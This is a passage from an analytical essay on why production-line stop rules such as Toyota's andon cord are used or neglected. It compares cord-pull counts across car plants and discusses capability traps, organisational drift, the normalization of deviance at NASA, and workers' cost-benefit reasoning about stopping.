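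NUMMI changed how it launched its next vehicle, a truck, in 1995. It gave the planning team extensive training in ergonomics, worked with suppliers on parts that were hard to fit, and had every worker rotate between at least two jobs from the first truck built. Reported injuries in the truck area over the first three months were nearly 30% lower than a year before. The line reached full output in 48 days, 29 days ahead of schedule, while the 1993 car had taken 77 days, 17 days behind schedule.

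The drop in injuries may be partly a drop in reporting, since the union's safety representative said some workers still felt too intimidated to go to the medical department. The faster launch is harder to dismiss, and it shows that NUMMI could protect workers better without losing production. This counts against the view that everything harmful in such a plant is essential to its efficiency.

NUMMI's neglect of health and safety was partly a failure to copy Toyota, since Takaoka, its sister plant in Japan, had five times as many health and safety staff per worker. But Takaoka's production workers were young men, and the union's safety representative at NUMMI said that the Japanese plant moved people off the line by their early thirties. A job that a plant can fill only with people under 35 may be overloaded even if nobody pulls the cord.

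A union complaint, a state inspection and a contract revealed the overloaded jobs at NUMMI, after workers had spent about two months forcing parts into cars. Parker and Slaughter had argued that the cord could not replace collective rights like these. Adler and colleagues, who disagreed with them about much else, thought that a more effective union would have raised the problem earlier and that better managers would have listened to it. In 1996, when injuries were not falling as fast as planned, NUMMI's managers brought in a consultant to redesign the safety system and did not consult the union.

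## What counts of cord pulls show

In 2007 the BBC reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the andon cord 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice a week. The BBC attributed Ford's figure to "generations of mistrust" between workers and managers. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2*, which quotes the report, also treats the numbers as a measure of whether people feel safe pointing out a problem. Parker and Slaughter's critique suggests a different reading, in which Georgetown's 2,000 pulls are a sign that the line runs so close to its limit that workers constantly fall behind.

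The BBC stated both numbers as fact without giving a source for either. Its report opens inside the Georgetown plant, so Toyota probably supplied the larger one. The source of Ford's figure is harder to guess, and "twice a week" sounds more like a remark than an average from a log.

### Other counts from Georgetown

Other figures for Georgetown are much higher. Tierney's *Big Three play catch-up to Toyota plant prowess*, a Detroit News report from about 2004, gives 2,500 pulls a shift. The plant's virtual tour, according to Miller, gives 5,000 a day, which is the same rate with two shifts a day. Both figures may have come from the same office at the plant, so they hardly count as independent confirmation. Either figure amounts to 25,000 pulls over a five-day week, more than twelve times the BBC's figure.

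IndustryWeek's *Toyota Alters Face Of Production* reports that Georgetown's lines commonly stop hundreds of times a shift. Flinchbaugh estimates from Kazuhiro Mishina's 1995 Harvard case about the plant that workers complete 550 jobs for every andon signal that stops the line. He doesn't say whether he means jobs at one station or vehicles passing through a whole segment, but one station fits IndustryWeek's figure better. At 55 seconds per vehicle, a station completes about 520 jobs in an eight-hour shift, so each station would stop the line about once a shift, and a line of 500 stations would stop hundreds of times. If he meant a whole segment, the same line would stop only about 15 times a shift.

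The table converts all five figures to common rates, assuming two shifts a day, five days a week and the virtual tour's output of 2,000 vehicles a day. For Mishina's data, it also assumes that each vehicle passes 250 to 500 stations, Flinchbaugh's range for an assembly plant.

| Source | What it counts | Figure given | Per shift | Per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean Blog, quoting the BBC | Pulls | 2,000 a week | 200 | 0.2 |
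| Tierney | Pulls | 2,500 a shift | 2,500 | 2.5 |
| Miller, from the virtual tour | Pulls | 5,000 a day | 2,500 | 2.5 |
| IndustryWeek | Stops | Hundreds a shift | Hundreds | 0.2 or more |
| Flinchbaugh, from Mishina | Stops | One per 550 jobs | 450 to 900 | 0.45 to 0.9 |

Toyota now says the plant employs close to 10,000 people, and the table assumes 10,000 vehicles a week, so the number of pulls per vehicle is roughly the number of pulls per employee per week. An average employee therefore pulls the cord once every five weeks on the BBC's figure, or once every two working days on the higher figure. Both averages understate the rate among assembly-line workers, because the 10,000 include people who make engines.

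The BBC may have counted stops and called them pulls. It describes a worker, Laura Wilshire, finding a badly fitted seatbelt and pulling a cord, "stopping the production line", as if every pull did so. Two thousand stops a week would be 200 a shift, which agrees with IndustryWeek and would mean that about 8% of pulls stop the line. That also fits what Graban saw at Takaoka, where pulls were almost constant but the line stopped only once. This explanation is unconfirmed, however. The BBC's source might have counted only part of the plant, or the reporter might have written "week" for "shift". Counts can also differ by up to a factor of two depending on whether they include the team leader's second pull, which cancels the call. A real fall of more than 90% between 2004 and 2007 seems least likely.

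Tierney adds that stoppages at Georgetown came to only six to eight minutes a shift. That is about a second for each of several hundred stops, so the figure can't cover every stop in the plant. It could be the average for one segment. If each of 33 stations stopped its segment once a shift, seven minutes would allow about 13 seconds per stop, which is believable. By that measure Georgetown lost about 1.5% of its working time. Gary Convis, who was managing the plant when Tierney visited, had earlier estimated that stoppages at NUMMI came to half an hour a shift.

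### Whether good parts or spare time could explain Ford's two pulls

The BBC's comparison doesn't give Dearborn's output, but the gap between the plants is too wide for the missing figure to matter much. If Dearborn built only 1,000 trucks a week, a tenth of the output assumed for Georgetown, two pulls a week would be one for every 500 trucks, compared with one for every five cars at Georgetown using the BBC's low figure.

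Good parts cannot plausibly explain so few pulls. If Dearborn's workers had called for help with every problem, they would have noticed a fault or fallen behind on at most one truck in 500. At Georgetown, one of the best plants in North America, 5% of cars still needed further work after they left the line, according to Tierney.

Spare time is a better explanation, but it isn't sufficient. Nearly every pull that Ballé saw on Toyota lines came from a worker who was running late, and workers at GM Fremont had about 15 free seconds in every minute. If jobs at Dearborn left as much spare time, Ford's workers would have had no reason to make most of the pulls made at Georgetown, however willing they were to pull the cord. The BBC and Tierney both describe pulls over faulty parts or fittings, which are more interesting to read about than lateness. But spare time doesn't prevent bad parts from arriving.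 Even if only one in fifty of Georgetown's 25,000 weekly pulls concerned a bad part, that would be 500 a week.

If the BBC's figure is anywhere near right, workers at Dearborn almost certainly saw faults and did not pull the cord. The count does not show why. They may have been afraid to, thought it pointless, or been used to leaving faults for repair at the end of the line.

### What Georgetown's high count could mean

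The number of pulls per vehicle equals the number of problems per vehicle times the share of problems for which somebody pulls the cord. Georgetown's 2.5 pulls per car could mean that workers reported all of 2.5 problems or half of five. People who credit quick help are making a claim about the share, while Parker and Slaughter are making one about the number of problems, particularly how often workers run out of time. Both could be right about Georgetown, since a plant can give workers too little time and still help them quickly when they pull the cord.

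Ohno seems to have recognised this. Miller reports him saying that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad. Convis told Tierney that a Toyota line running 100% of the time is a problem, because life isn't perfect. Parker and Slaughter would suspect managers who think this way of looking for slack.

The workforces differed too. Tens of thousands of people applied to Georgetown and went through long tests and interviews, which critics say weeded out nonconformists, and union drives there failed. Workers chosen for their readiness to follow instructions may pull the cord often because Toyota tells them to, rather than out of trust or exhaustion. National culture is a weaker explanation. Georgetown's workers were Americans, and according to Lean Blog, Brad Schmidt, Graban's guide in Japan, told him that speaking up about problems "doesn't come naturally" to Japanese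 workers either, because they value harmony. Schmidt saw the cord as a way to make speaking up easier.

A third plant makes the link between pulls and quality look weaker. General Motors had hung andon cords at its factory in Oshawa, near Toronto, about a year and a half before Tierney wrote. A supervisor told her that workers used to pull them 17 times a day, and the plant was now aiming for six. Yet Oshawa won J.D. Power's North American quality award for 2003, so a plant with very few pulls can evidently deliver good cars. But the award reflects what owners experience, and a plant can please owners by repairing faults before it ships the cars, which costs more than preventing them.

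Tierney suspected that the target might encourage workers to look less hard for faults. If pulls at Oshawa then fell to six a day, managers could not tell from that number whether they had removed the problems or discouraged people from reporting them.

### Ford's team leaders at Dearborn

Jeffrey Liker, who co-wrote *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*, later gave Graban a fuller account of Dearborn, published on Lean Blog. Ford had worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years before the plant opened. It created a team leader role, and the leaders, trained in problem-solving, were to stay off the line so they could respond to pulls. Ford therefore knew that someone had to respond when a worker pulled the cord.

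Ford's finance staff then looked at Kentucky Truck, a sister plant that built the same F-series trucks without team leaders. They told the Dearborn plant that they would compare the two plants' output and quality, and would eliminate the team leader role if the comparison didn't show that it was worth keeping. Dearborn could do nothing about this, and the role was eliminated.

The test was hard for a new plant to pass. Team leaders cost money from the first day, while any benefit depends on workers learning to call them and on leaders having time to remove the causes of the calls. Liker believes the approach would have worked given time and the right conditions, but says he cannot prove it. He also blames the older culture, including the "bumping and bidding" system, under which workers used their seniority to claim jobs. He thinks the BBC was right about mistrust but didn't look far enough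 into its causes.

He doesn't say whether Ford removed the team leaders before or after the BBC's report, and knowing this would make his account much more informative. If the team leaders were still there, workers hardly pulled the cord even though someone was ready to help. That would support the BBC's explanation and suggest that quick help is not enough, at least at first. If the team leaders had already gone, nobody had the job of responding to a pull. Advocates of quick help would then expect a rate as low as two pulls a week, and the workers' feelings about management might have had little to do with it.

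### Records that would separate the explanations

Dearborn could have settled some of this by comparing its own records of pulls from the months before and after the role ended. A fall from hundreds to two would suggest that the loss of help was the cause, while a steady two would suggest an earlier cause. Pulls at Kentucky Truck could not have provided the same comparison, because the plant had no team leaders and a call there meant something different.

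Line speed would provide another test. When a plant slows its line because sales are weak, workers get more time per vehicle, but the parts are no better. If most pulls reflect tight timing, pulls per vehicle should drop within days. Pulls for faulty parts should stay about the same, or rise because workers have more time to look. A plant would need to record the reason for each pull to see this, since the total combines both kinds.

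A useful record would also show who came after each pull, how long they took, whether anyone changed the job, and whether the same worker pulled the cord again the next time a similar fault appeared. Plants would also need to count the faults that inspectors find later and trace each one back to a station where somebody could have seen it, because a record of pulls leaves out every time a worker did not report a fault.

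A slump in quality at Georgetown would have been a good test of what drives cord pulls, but Tierney gives no pull counts for that period. About three years before Tierney wrote, the share of cars coming off the line without defects was slipping. Some managers had become overconfident, and recruits from the Big Three were not in the habit of talking to line workers. The head of manufacturing began to spend hours a day on the floor to set an example. Pulls should have fallen during the slump if they depend on trust, even as faults increased, but risen if they depend mainly on how much goes wrong.

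### American plants since 2024

Executives have since spoken openly about quality at American plants, though not about the cord. In July 2024 Carlos Tavares, then chief executive of Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, told analysts that too many of the company's American-built vehicles needed rework. Lean Blog reports that he singled out the Sterling Heights plant, which builds the Ram 1500 pickup, for a poor direct run rate, a measure of how many trucks come off the line needing no repair. In July 2026 Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, told the Detroit News that in his forty years in the industry he had watched Ford fall in and out of love with quality "like four times".

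Both men made admissions that reflected badly on their companies, which makes them believable on the main point. Tavares's remark shows that faults were leaving the stations at Sterling Heights, but not whether workers had noticed or reported them. Commenters in an online discussion disagreed about whether he was being honest or blaming the people who built the trucks. One described workers who reported problems early and got no response. Graban takes this as a sign of futility, and he thinks people more often go quiet because nothing happened the last time they spoke up than because they are afraid.

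For the same post, Graban read about sixty anonymous reviews by workers at Ford plants in Louisville, Kansas City and Wayne, Michigan, most of them from the past two years. A Louisville assembler wrote in December 2025, "Only numbers matter not quality like they preach. The line doesn't stop." A worker in Michigan wrote in June 2026 that the plant would do whatever it took to keep the line running. Graban had heard much the same in the mid-1990s at GM's Livonia engine plant, where a machining worker told him he wanted to stop the line for his quality checks but management said to keep it going.

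The reviews are weak evidence, as Graban says. Nobody can check who wrote them, people with a grievance may be likelier to post, and most contributors write about pay, shifts, heat and supervisors. None of the Ford reviews he read used the word "andon". A complaint that the line doesn't stop may be about the pace of work rather than a defect. Graban found similar remarks about BMW and Mercedes plants in the American South, so the complaint isn't limited to Detroit's companies. He offers no matching sample from Toyota's own assembly plants, so a reader can't tell whether Ford's workers complain about this more than Toyota's do.

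The most specific review comes from an employee of Hino, a Toyota subsidiary since 2001 that ran its own plants. In 2019 a logistics employee at its West Virginia truck plant wrote that the plant was short of people, and that team leaders were usually covering a station and "not really available to lead their team". The review is one anonymous opinion, but a researcher could check its account against staffing records, unlike a general complaint that management prefers quantity to quality. Graban is now asking people who worked at Ford, GM or Stellantis who came when somebody reported a problem, how quickly they came, and what they did. He still considers the question of Ford's two pulls open.

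## The view that delivery pressure wears stop rules down over time

No account of Van Nuys mentions GM taking back the workers' right to stop the line, yet within months, with the plant behind schedule, supervisors were telling them to keep it running. Several researchers think delivery pressure can undo a stop rule like this, usually more slowly, even if nobody repeals it or acts in bad faith. Whenever a team is behind, somebody skips a little of the work that makes stopping worthwhile, such as looking for the cause of the last fault, and output rises that week as a result. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman of the MIT Sloan School of Management have developed this view in the most detail, using system dynamics, a way of modelling how quantities build up and affect one another over time. They call the result the capability trap.

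### How the capability trap works

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, start from the fact that a team's output depends on how many hours it works and how much usable product it gets from each hour. They call the second quantity capability. Training, maintenance and searching for root causes build it up, while wear, staff changes and outdated procedures erode it.

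A manager whose team is short of its target can press people to work harder or to improve the process. Harder work raises output the same day, while improvement takes a few months for something simple, like the yield of a machine, and can take several years for product development. When people have already given up their breaks and worked overtime, the only hours left to take are the ones they spend on improvement. They put off a maintenance stop or skip the meeting about last week's defects. Output rises because they spend more hours on production and the process has not yet had time to get worse.

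Eventually the process gets worse, so the team misses its target again and has even less time for improvement. The same loop can also help a team, since a better process leaves more time to improve it further, but in most of the organisations Repenning and Sterman studied, it made the process worse.

Stopping a line to find the cause of a defect is improvement work in this sense. An employee of an American car maker told the researchers about team leaders who had to hit their "pack counts", or units packed per day. When told that a fifth of their output was garbage and that they should stop the line to fix the problem, they answered that they could not hit the count "without running like crazy". They were probably right about that day's count, but the fault would still be there the next day and they would have to rush again.

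### An invented example

In this made-up example, a team works 40 hours a week and spends 5 of them fixing the causes of problems. In the other 35 hours it makes 100 units an hour, or 3,500 a week. The team then stops fixing causes and spends all 40 hours on production. Its output rises to 4,000 in the first week, but from the second week its productivity falls by 5% a week. The last column compares the team's total output with what it would have made at 3,500 a week.

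| Week | Output | Total ahead or behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 500 ahead |
| 2 | 3,800 | 800 ahead |
| 3 | 3,610 | 910 ahead |
| 4 | 3,429 | 839 ahead |
| 5 | 3,258 | 597 ahead |
| 6 | 3,095 | 192 ahead |
| 7 | 2,940 | 368 behind |

Weekly output drops below the old level in week four, but a manager who reviews the first month as a whole will see a 6% gain. Cumulative output does not fall behind until week seven.

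If the team restores the 5 hours in week five, it will make about 2,850 units that week instead of 3,258, because it has fewer production hours and the process is still in poor shape. Repenning and Sterman call this pattern "worse before better". A manager who doesn't expect it will probably conclude that fixing the process doesn't work. The team could instead make up the shortfall with overtime, but by week eight it would need about 50 hours to make its original 3,500 units.

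A decline of 5% a week is fast. If output fell by 1% a week instead, it would not drop below 3,500 until week 15, and the total would not fall behind until week 29. By then the manager may have a different job, and few people would connect the shortfall with a decision made half a year earlier.

### Why managers blame the workers

Managers could escape the trap if they recognized it. Repenning and Sterman think managers usually learn the wrong lesson from experience, because people look for causes close in time and place to their effects. When a machine operator produces a lot of defects, managers see the operator but not the maintenance that somebody skipped months earlier.

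Suppose a manager pressures workers to spend six more hours each per week on production. They find two of those hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing and take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output but not where it came from, and concludes that people had been slacking for six hours a week, three times the real amount. When the process later deteriorates and output falls, the manager assumes the workers have started slacking again.

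Repenning and Sterman call this a self-confirming attribution error. Workers make it worse by hiding their shortcuts, since few people want to tell their manager they can't meet all their targets. When the manager discovers the shortcuts, they look like proof that the workers can't be trusted, so the manager monitors them more closely.

The Mazda managers who filmed a worker after she kept pulling the cord may have made the same error. They could have sincerely believed that she was the problem, and need not have been looking for slack.

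### Two programmes at one car maker

The fullest evidence comes from a division of an American car maker that designs and makes electronic components. Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, compared two programmes that the same executive led there, one a great success and the other mostly a failure. Repenning conducted 64 interviews with 56 people, from senior managers to machine operators, and checked their recollections against company records and his own observation of the work. Everyone he interviewed could read and challenge the finished case histories.

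The successful programme set out to reduce the time that parts spent in the factory. Before it began, supervisors had to keep every worker and machine busy, and those who missed their targets expected their managers to "beat up" on them. If the target was 200 units, they packed exactly 200. Some built up secret stocks to keep their machines running. Between 1988 and 1995, the division cut the average time from about fifteen days to less than one. Quality improved, and the division freed enough space that it no longer needed two planned factories.

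The other programme, in product development, included something very like a stop rule. In each project, engineers could not take a design past a point the division called the "wall of innovation" until they had proven and documented every component and technology in the design. The first project to use the new process had a deadline and depended on many unproven technologies. One engineer recalled, "we crashed through the wall of innovation and never looked back."

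The engineers did not object to the rule. Several called the new process good, and one hoped to work some day on a project that followed it. But it added tasks to their existing work, and another engineer said that missing a product launch was the only thing "they shoot you for around here". Engineers also reported design phases as complete when they weren't, and called the weekly progress review the "liars' club". Senior managers blamed the engineers' lack of discipline. The manager in charge thought Western engineers resisted discipline, unlike the Japanese and the Germans.

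Repenning and Sterman explain the different outcomes mainly by how long each programme took to show results. Manufacturing cycles never lasted more than a month, so managers had to persist for only a few months before the gains appeared and gave people more time. Development projects took over three years, so by the time any benefit arrived, too much else would have changed for anyone to be sure what had caused it. They predict that the trap is most likely where improvement takes a long time to pay off, where many other things change in the meantime, and where people and machines have little spare capacity.

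That explanation is plausible, but two programmes cannot establish it. The researchers chose them because their results were so different, and most interviewees already knew the outcomes. The development programme's engineers also began without computers powerful enough for the new design software, and when better ones came, the rest of the company couldn't use the files. Ordinary poor preparation may therefore explain some of the programme's failure, though managers in a hurry to deliver also tend to prepare badly.

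### Getting out at Du Pont and Lima

The chemical company Du Pont provides a better test, because it has figures for plants that did not take part. In 1991 it found that it spent 10 to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its equipment ran 10 to 15% less of the time. Years of cost-cutting had reduced planned maintenance, so more machines broke down and mechanics had to spend their time on repairs. Operators who were already behind became less willing to shut down a working machine for maintenance.

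A team at Du Pont turned this cycle into a role-playing game in which people ran an imaginary plant. Players who put off maintenance did well for a while, but then their plant declined. About 1,200 employees had taken part by the end of 1992. At the plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, pump reliability improved by 12% each time cumulative operating experience doubled, compared with 5% at 23 similar plants that had not. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at the plants that adopted it and rose by 7% at the others. Repenning and Sterman do not say how Du Pont chose the plants. If the keenest managers volunteered, some of the difference may be due to them.

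BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, introduced the same game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, as managers who had played it expected. Pumps that used to fail every 12 months eventually lasted an average of 58 months. One team stopped the refinery from burning off butane. The work took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known about the waste, and how to end it, for eight years.

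The butane case is evidence against the view that workers only need permission to fix things. Nobody had forbidden the repair, and it was cheap, but the team's members had come to believe that they had no time for such work and couldn't make a difference. The case also doesn't quite fit the capability trap, since a refinery could surely have found two weeks in eight years. The team's beliefs about its time seem to have mattered more than how much time it had.

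### A bank that lowered its standard without deciding to

In a trap like Du Pont's, people know they are putting something off. But a standard can also slip until people forget it was higher. Oliva and Sterman (2001) studied this at a large British bank's consumer-lending centre in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*. They built a mathematical model and fitted it with statistical estimates, interviews, observation and the bank's records.

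When more loan requests came in than employees could handle, they worked overtime and spent less time on each customer. If the pressure lasted, everyone came to regard the shorter time as normal. Managers who then used the time spent per request to decide how many people they needed would conclude that they could manage with fewer. A temporary staff shortage could permanently lower the standard of service and cost the bank revenue.

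Oliva and Sterman think services are especially vulnerable because they depend heavily on labour and their quality is hard to measure. A loan officer who leaves out a useful question produces no scrap. Some kinds of factory work have the same weakness. If inspectors start spending three seconds on each weld instead of five, no rejected parts pile up as a warning, and a stop rule that depends on their spotting bad welds will be used less often.

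Oliva's later simulation, in *Tradeoffs in Responses to Work Pressure in the Service Industry* (2002), showed that a firm's response to work pressure could account for falling quality, high staff turnover and low profits together. It didn't show that this response caused the problems in any particular firm, and low wages could explain some of the turnover just as well.

### When interruptions pile up

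Quality at the bank declined gradually, but an overloaded organisation can also fail within minutes. *Disaster Dynamics*, by Jenny Rudolph of Boston College and Repenning (2002), begins with the worst accident in aviation history. On 27 March 1977, a bomb at Las Palmas airport forced two Boeing 747s to divert to Tenerife, where they collided on the runway, killing 583 people. In their account, the KLM crew had to deal with a strict limit on their working hours, runways too narrow for a 747, drifting cloud and garbled messages from the control tower. None of these was very unusual, but after this series of small problems the KLM captain began his takeoff without the required clearance from the tower.

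The two researchers built a model of a crew or other group that faces a steady flow of interruptions it knows how to handle. Unresolved interruptions accumulate. The rate at which the group needs to work is the number waiting divided by the time in which it wants to clear them. Stress is this required rate divided by the group's normal rate. If a crew normally resolves 10 interruptions a minute and wants to clear everything within a minute, then 10 waiting give a stress of 1, and 20 give a stress of 2.

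Moderate stress makes the crew work faster, which reduces the backlog. Beyond a certain point, more stress causes mistakes and slows people down, so the backlog grows and raises the stress further. Rudolph and Repenning compare this to blocking the drain of a bath while the tap is running.

In the model, when the flow of interruptions doubled for one minute, the crew's performance improved and soon returned to normal. When the flow rose by 120% for one minute, performance improved briefly and then collapsed, and it did not recover after the flow returned to its usual rate. The larger surge exceeded the smaller one by only about as many interruptions as normally arrive in 12 seconds.

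Rudolph and Repenning did not fit the model to measurements from a real organisation, so the 120% figure can't be used as a safety limit. The model also relies on the Yerkes-Dodson law, which says that performance first rises and then falls with stress. The law comes from an experiment in which mice ran through a maze and received electric shocks, and critics doubt that it holds as widely as people claim. Rudolph and Repenning answer that the evidence is better for tasks that people must finish within minutes or hours. They limit their argument to those tasks, so it applies to pressure during a single shift on an assembly line but not to pressure that lasts a year.

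Evidence from hospitals supports the idea of a tipping point. In *Stress on the Ward* (2015), Ludwig Kuntz, Roman Mennicken and Stefan Scholtes analysed the records of 82,280 seriously ill patients in 83 German hospitals. Deaths rose sharply once a department was more than about 92.5% full. Among patients who experienced such crowding in their first week, it caused about one in seven deaths. The study was observational, but the sample is large and deaths are hard to misreport.

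The model also helps to show when a stop is itself dangerous. Pulling an andon cord interrupts a team leader. A leader with one other call waiting can handle the interruption, but a leader already past the tipping point will answer every call more slowly because of it. Pausing to think carries a similar risk in an aircraft or an emergency department, because new problems keep arriving during the pause.

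Unlike a moving conveyor, one that has halted at the fixed position brings no new cars to the stations on that segment, so the leader can work through the backlog without it growing. A pull that stops the line may therefore do less harm than another pull that only asks for help. This would not be true of a line where a stop brought four managers with questions, because they would interrupt the leader more than the cars had.

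### Rasmussen's drift towards the safety boundary

Repenning and Sterman focus mostly on lost output. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, made a similar argument about accidents in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation as moving within three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, gives its people more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and has an accident if it crosses the third.

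Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do their jobs to avoid exhaustion. Both tend to move the organisation closer to an accident, and people usually can't see how close it is. Most dangerous work has several layers of protection, so someone can weaken one of them without any visible effect. A maintenance crew that skips a check finds that the plant still runs, partly because somebody else is still doing a different check, though that person may also be finding that the plant runs when they skip theirs.

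One of Rasmussen's examples was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, timetable and operation had each made decisions that seemed reasonable from their own position, but none could easily see how those decisions combined.

Rasmussen wanted organisations to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise coping near it. He did not think stricter rules would solve the problem, because nobody follows every instruction to the letter, which is why employees can halt an organisation by "working to rule". The andon's yellow lamp does a little to make the boundary visible, but only if someone pulls the cord. If workers drift into pulling it less often, the plant can lose this warning as well as its safety margin.

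Rasmussen's picture is very hard to prove wrong. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always find an earlier cost cut or shortcut and call it drift. If there is no accident, the same shortcuts can count as drift that has not yet reached the boundary. The picture also does not explain why some industries move the other way, such as airlines, which have become much safer despite decades of fierce competition. Regulators, accident investigators and pilots' unions resist the pressure, so the direction of drift depends on how strong that resistance is. Rasmussen allowed for such counter-pressure but gave no way to measure it.

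An organisation could still test the idea on its own stop rule by recording how often each condition for stopping arose and how often somebody waived it. If the share waived rose when deliveries were late and stayed up afterwards, that would be good evidence of drift, and the organisation would have it before an accident.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

NASA had such a record before it lost the shuttle Challenger. On 28 January 1986, hot gas leaked past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

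The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years in NASA's archives researching *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that managers had largely followed the safety rules, but that what they regarded as an acceptable risk had changed. She called this change the normalization of deviance. She had expected to find managers breaking the rules to keep to the launch schedule.

According to the design, hot gas should never have damaged the O-rings. When it damaged one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers investigated, calculated that the ring could lose more material and still seal, and noted that there was a second ring behind it. They formally accepted the risk, and NASA flew again. When engineers found more damage after later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted. They gradually came to expect damage that had once been a reason to stop.

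After a shuttle flight in April 1985, engineers found that an O-ring in one booster joint had burned through and that the ring behind it was damaged too. NASA then imposed a "launch constraint", which meant that no shuttle could fly until the problem was resolved or the constraint was formally waived. The constraint stayed in force, but Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, formally waived it for each flight that followed, including Challenger's last.

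The number of other problems may have made this easier. Rudolph and Repenning, citing Vaughan, note that the O-rings were one of many safety issues NASA had to settle in the time available. When reviewers have a long list of accepted risks to get through before a launch, they will pay little attention to another familiar one.

The strongest evidence against Vaughan's reading is that some engineers did not see the danger as normal. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the rocket's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, warned his managers in writing that the O-rings could cause a catastrophe and cost lives. On the night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to fly below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA's managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers reversed it over the engineers' objections. The presidential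 commission that investigated the accident concluded they had done so to accommodate a major customer.

That looks more like direct pressure on people who wanted to stop than like a slow change in what everyone thought was safe. Vaughan's account better explains why the engineers' position was so weak that night. They had accepted damaged O-rings in one review after another, so NASA's managers could reasonably ask what had changed, and the data on cold weather were thin. Without that history, a recommendation not to launch would probably have been much harder to overturn. But her account should not excuse the managers, who could have inherited a bad standard and still be at fault for ignoring a clear warning.

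Normalization is also difficult to tell from learning. Engineers ought to relax a limit when good evidence shows it was too strict, and every new machine has some surprises that turn out to be harmless. At NASA, the evidence was often only that the previous flight had come back. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little evidence that the next will be safe. It can help to ask whether anyone can explain why the damage occurs and what would make it worse. NASA's engineers could never fully explain these things, particularly for cold weather.

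The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 gave Vaughan's idea some independent support. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat this as a maintenance matter. On Columbia's last flight, a piece of foam damaged the wing, and all seven crew members died. The accident board saw clear similarities to Challenger. However, both cases came from the same agency, and investigators studied them because they ended in disaster.

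Researchers have since applied the idea to many industries but have done little to test it. Nicole Sedlar and colleagues (2023) reviewed studies of the normalization of deviance in high-risk work and found that production pressure and a lack of bad consequences came up repeatedly. They drew on other people's accounts, called their framework preliminary and asked for work with primary data. The research lacks a comparison with organisations that relaxed a limit under pressure and had no accident. Without it, researchers can describe how a stop rule wore away before a disaster, but they can't say how often the same wear leads to one.

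## The view that each worker weighs the cost of stopping

A stop rule weakens when individual workers see a problem and carry on. Some researchers start from the individual worker's decision. In their account, she compares what she will lose by stopping with what stopping is likely to achieve. She often carries on because the loss is immediate and falls on her, while most of the benefit comes later and goes to other people.

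Mark Graban, writing on Lean Blog about Toyota's 1992 booklet, calls this hesitation "arithmetic" rather than a problem of culture. A worker who pulls the cord draws attention at once, and people will connect her name with whatever happens next. If she leaves it alone, she avoids that attention and goes home at the usual time. The defect will still cause trouble for somebody, but later and somewhere else.

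### The decision as a sum

The following inequality is an illustration with invented numbers. A worker stops when

*c* < *qL* + *rB*

Here *c* is the worker's personal cost of stopping, *q* is the chance that somebody traces a fault she lets go back to her, and *L* is the penalty she then faces. The chance that stopping gets the problem fixed is *r*, and *B* is what the fix is worth to her, because it makes her job easier or because she cares about the customer.

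Suppose that *c* = 1, *q* = 0.02, *L* = 20 and *r* = 0. The right-hand side is 0.4, which is less than *c*, so she carries on. If *c* alone falls to 0.2, she stops. She would also stop with *c* = 1 if she had a 70% chance of getting a fix worth 1 to her, since the right-hand side would then be 1.1. A manager could instead make her stop by raising the penalty above 50, but a worker who fears a penalty that large will also try harder to make sure nobody can trace the fault.

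Doubt makes stopping less attractive. If the worker thinks there is only a chance *p* that the fault is real, she has to multiply the right-hand side by *p*. With *c* at 0.2 and the right-hand side at 0.4, she stops only if she is more than 50% sure. Toyota wants workers to pull the cord on a mere suspicion. A worker who is 10% sure would stop only if *c* were below 0.04, so a false alarm must have almost no consequences for her. Graban thinks the real test of a supervisor is how they respond to the fifth pull, or to a pull from a worker who has just been wrong twice in a row.

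Delivery pressure can change several of these numbers at once. The next table compares an ordinary day with a day when the plant is behind, again with invented figures.

| Term | Ordinary day | Behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| *c*, cost of stopping | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| *q*, chance of tracing the fault | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| *L*, penalty | 20 | 20 |
| *r*, chance of a fix | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| *B*, value of the fix | 1 | 1 |
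| *qL* + *rB* | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Decision | Stop | Carry on |

Under delivery pressure, the cost of stopping rises because everyone is watching the output and colleagues will have to make up the loss. The chance of a fix falls because the team leader is covering a station and nobody has time to look for causes. Faults are harder to trace when many cars leave the line with them. The penalty for letting a fault pass could also fall, since a supervisor who has told everybody to keep running, as some did at Van Nuys, is badly placed to punish a worker who obeyed. The value of a fix is harder to predict, though a worker who is struggling to keep up may want help more than usual.

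In this example, the three changes together stop her from pulling the cord, though none would have done so alone. A manager who looked at any one of them could therefore honestly conclude that it had done no harm.

### Fear and futility

A worker may keep quiet because she expects trouble (a high *c*) or because she expects nothing to happen (a low *r*). *Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) argues that powerful forces in many organisations lead employees to withhold information about problems. Their shorter version, *Sounds of Silence*, describes a shared perception that speaking up is dangerous, futile or both.

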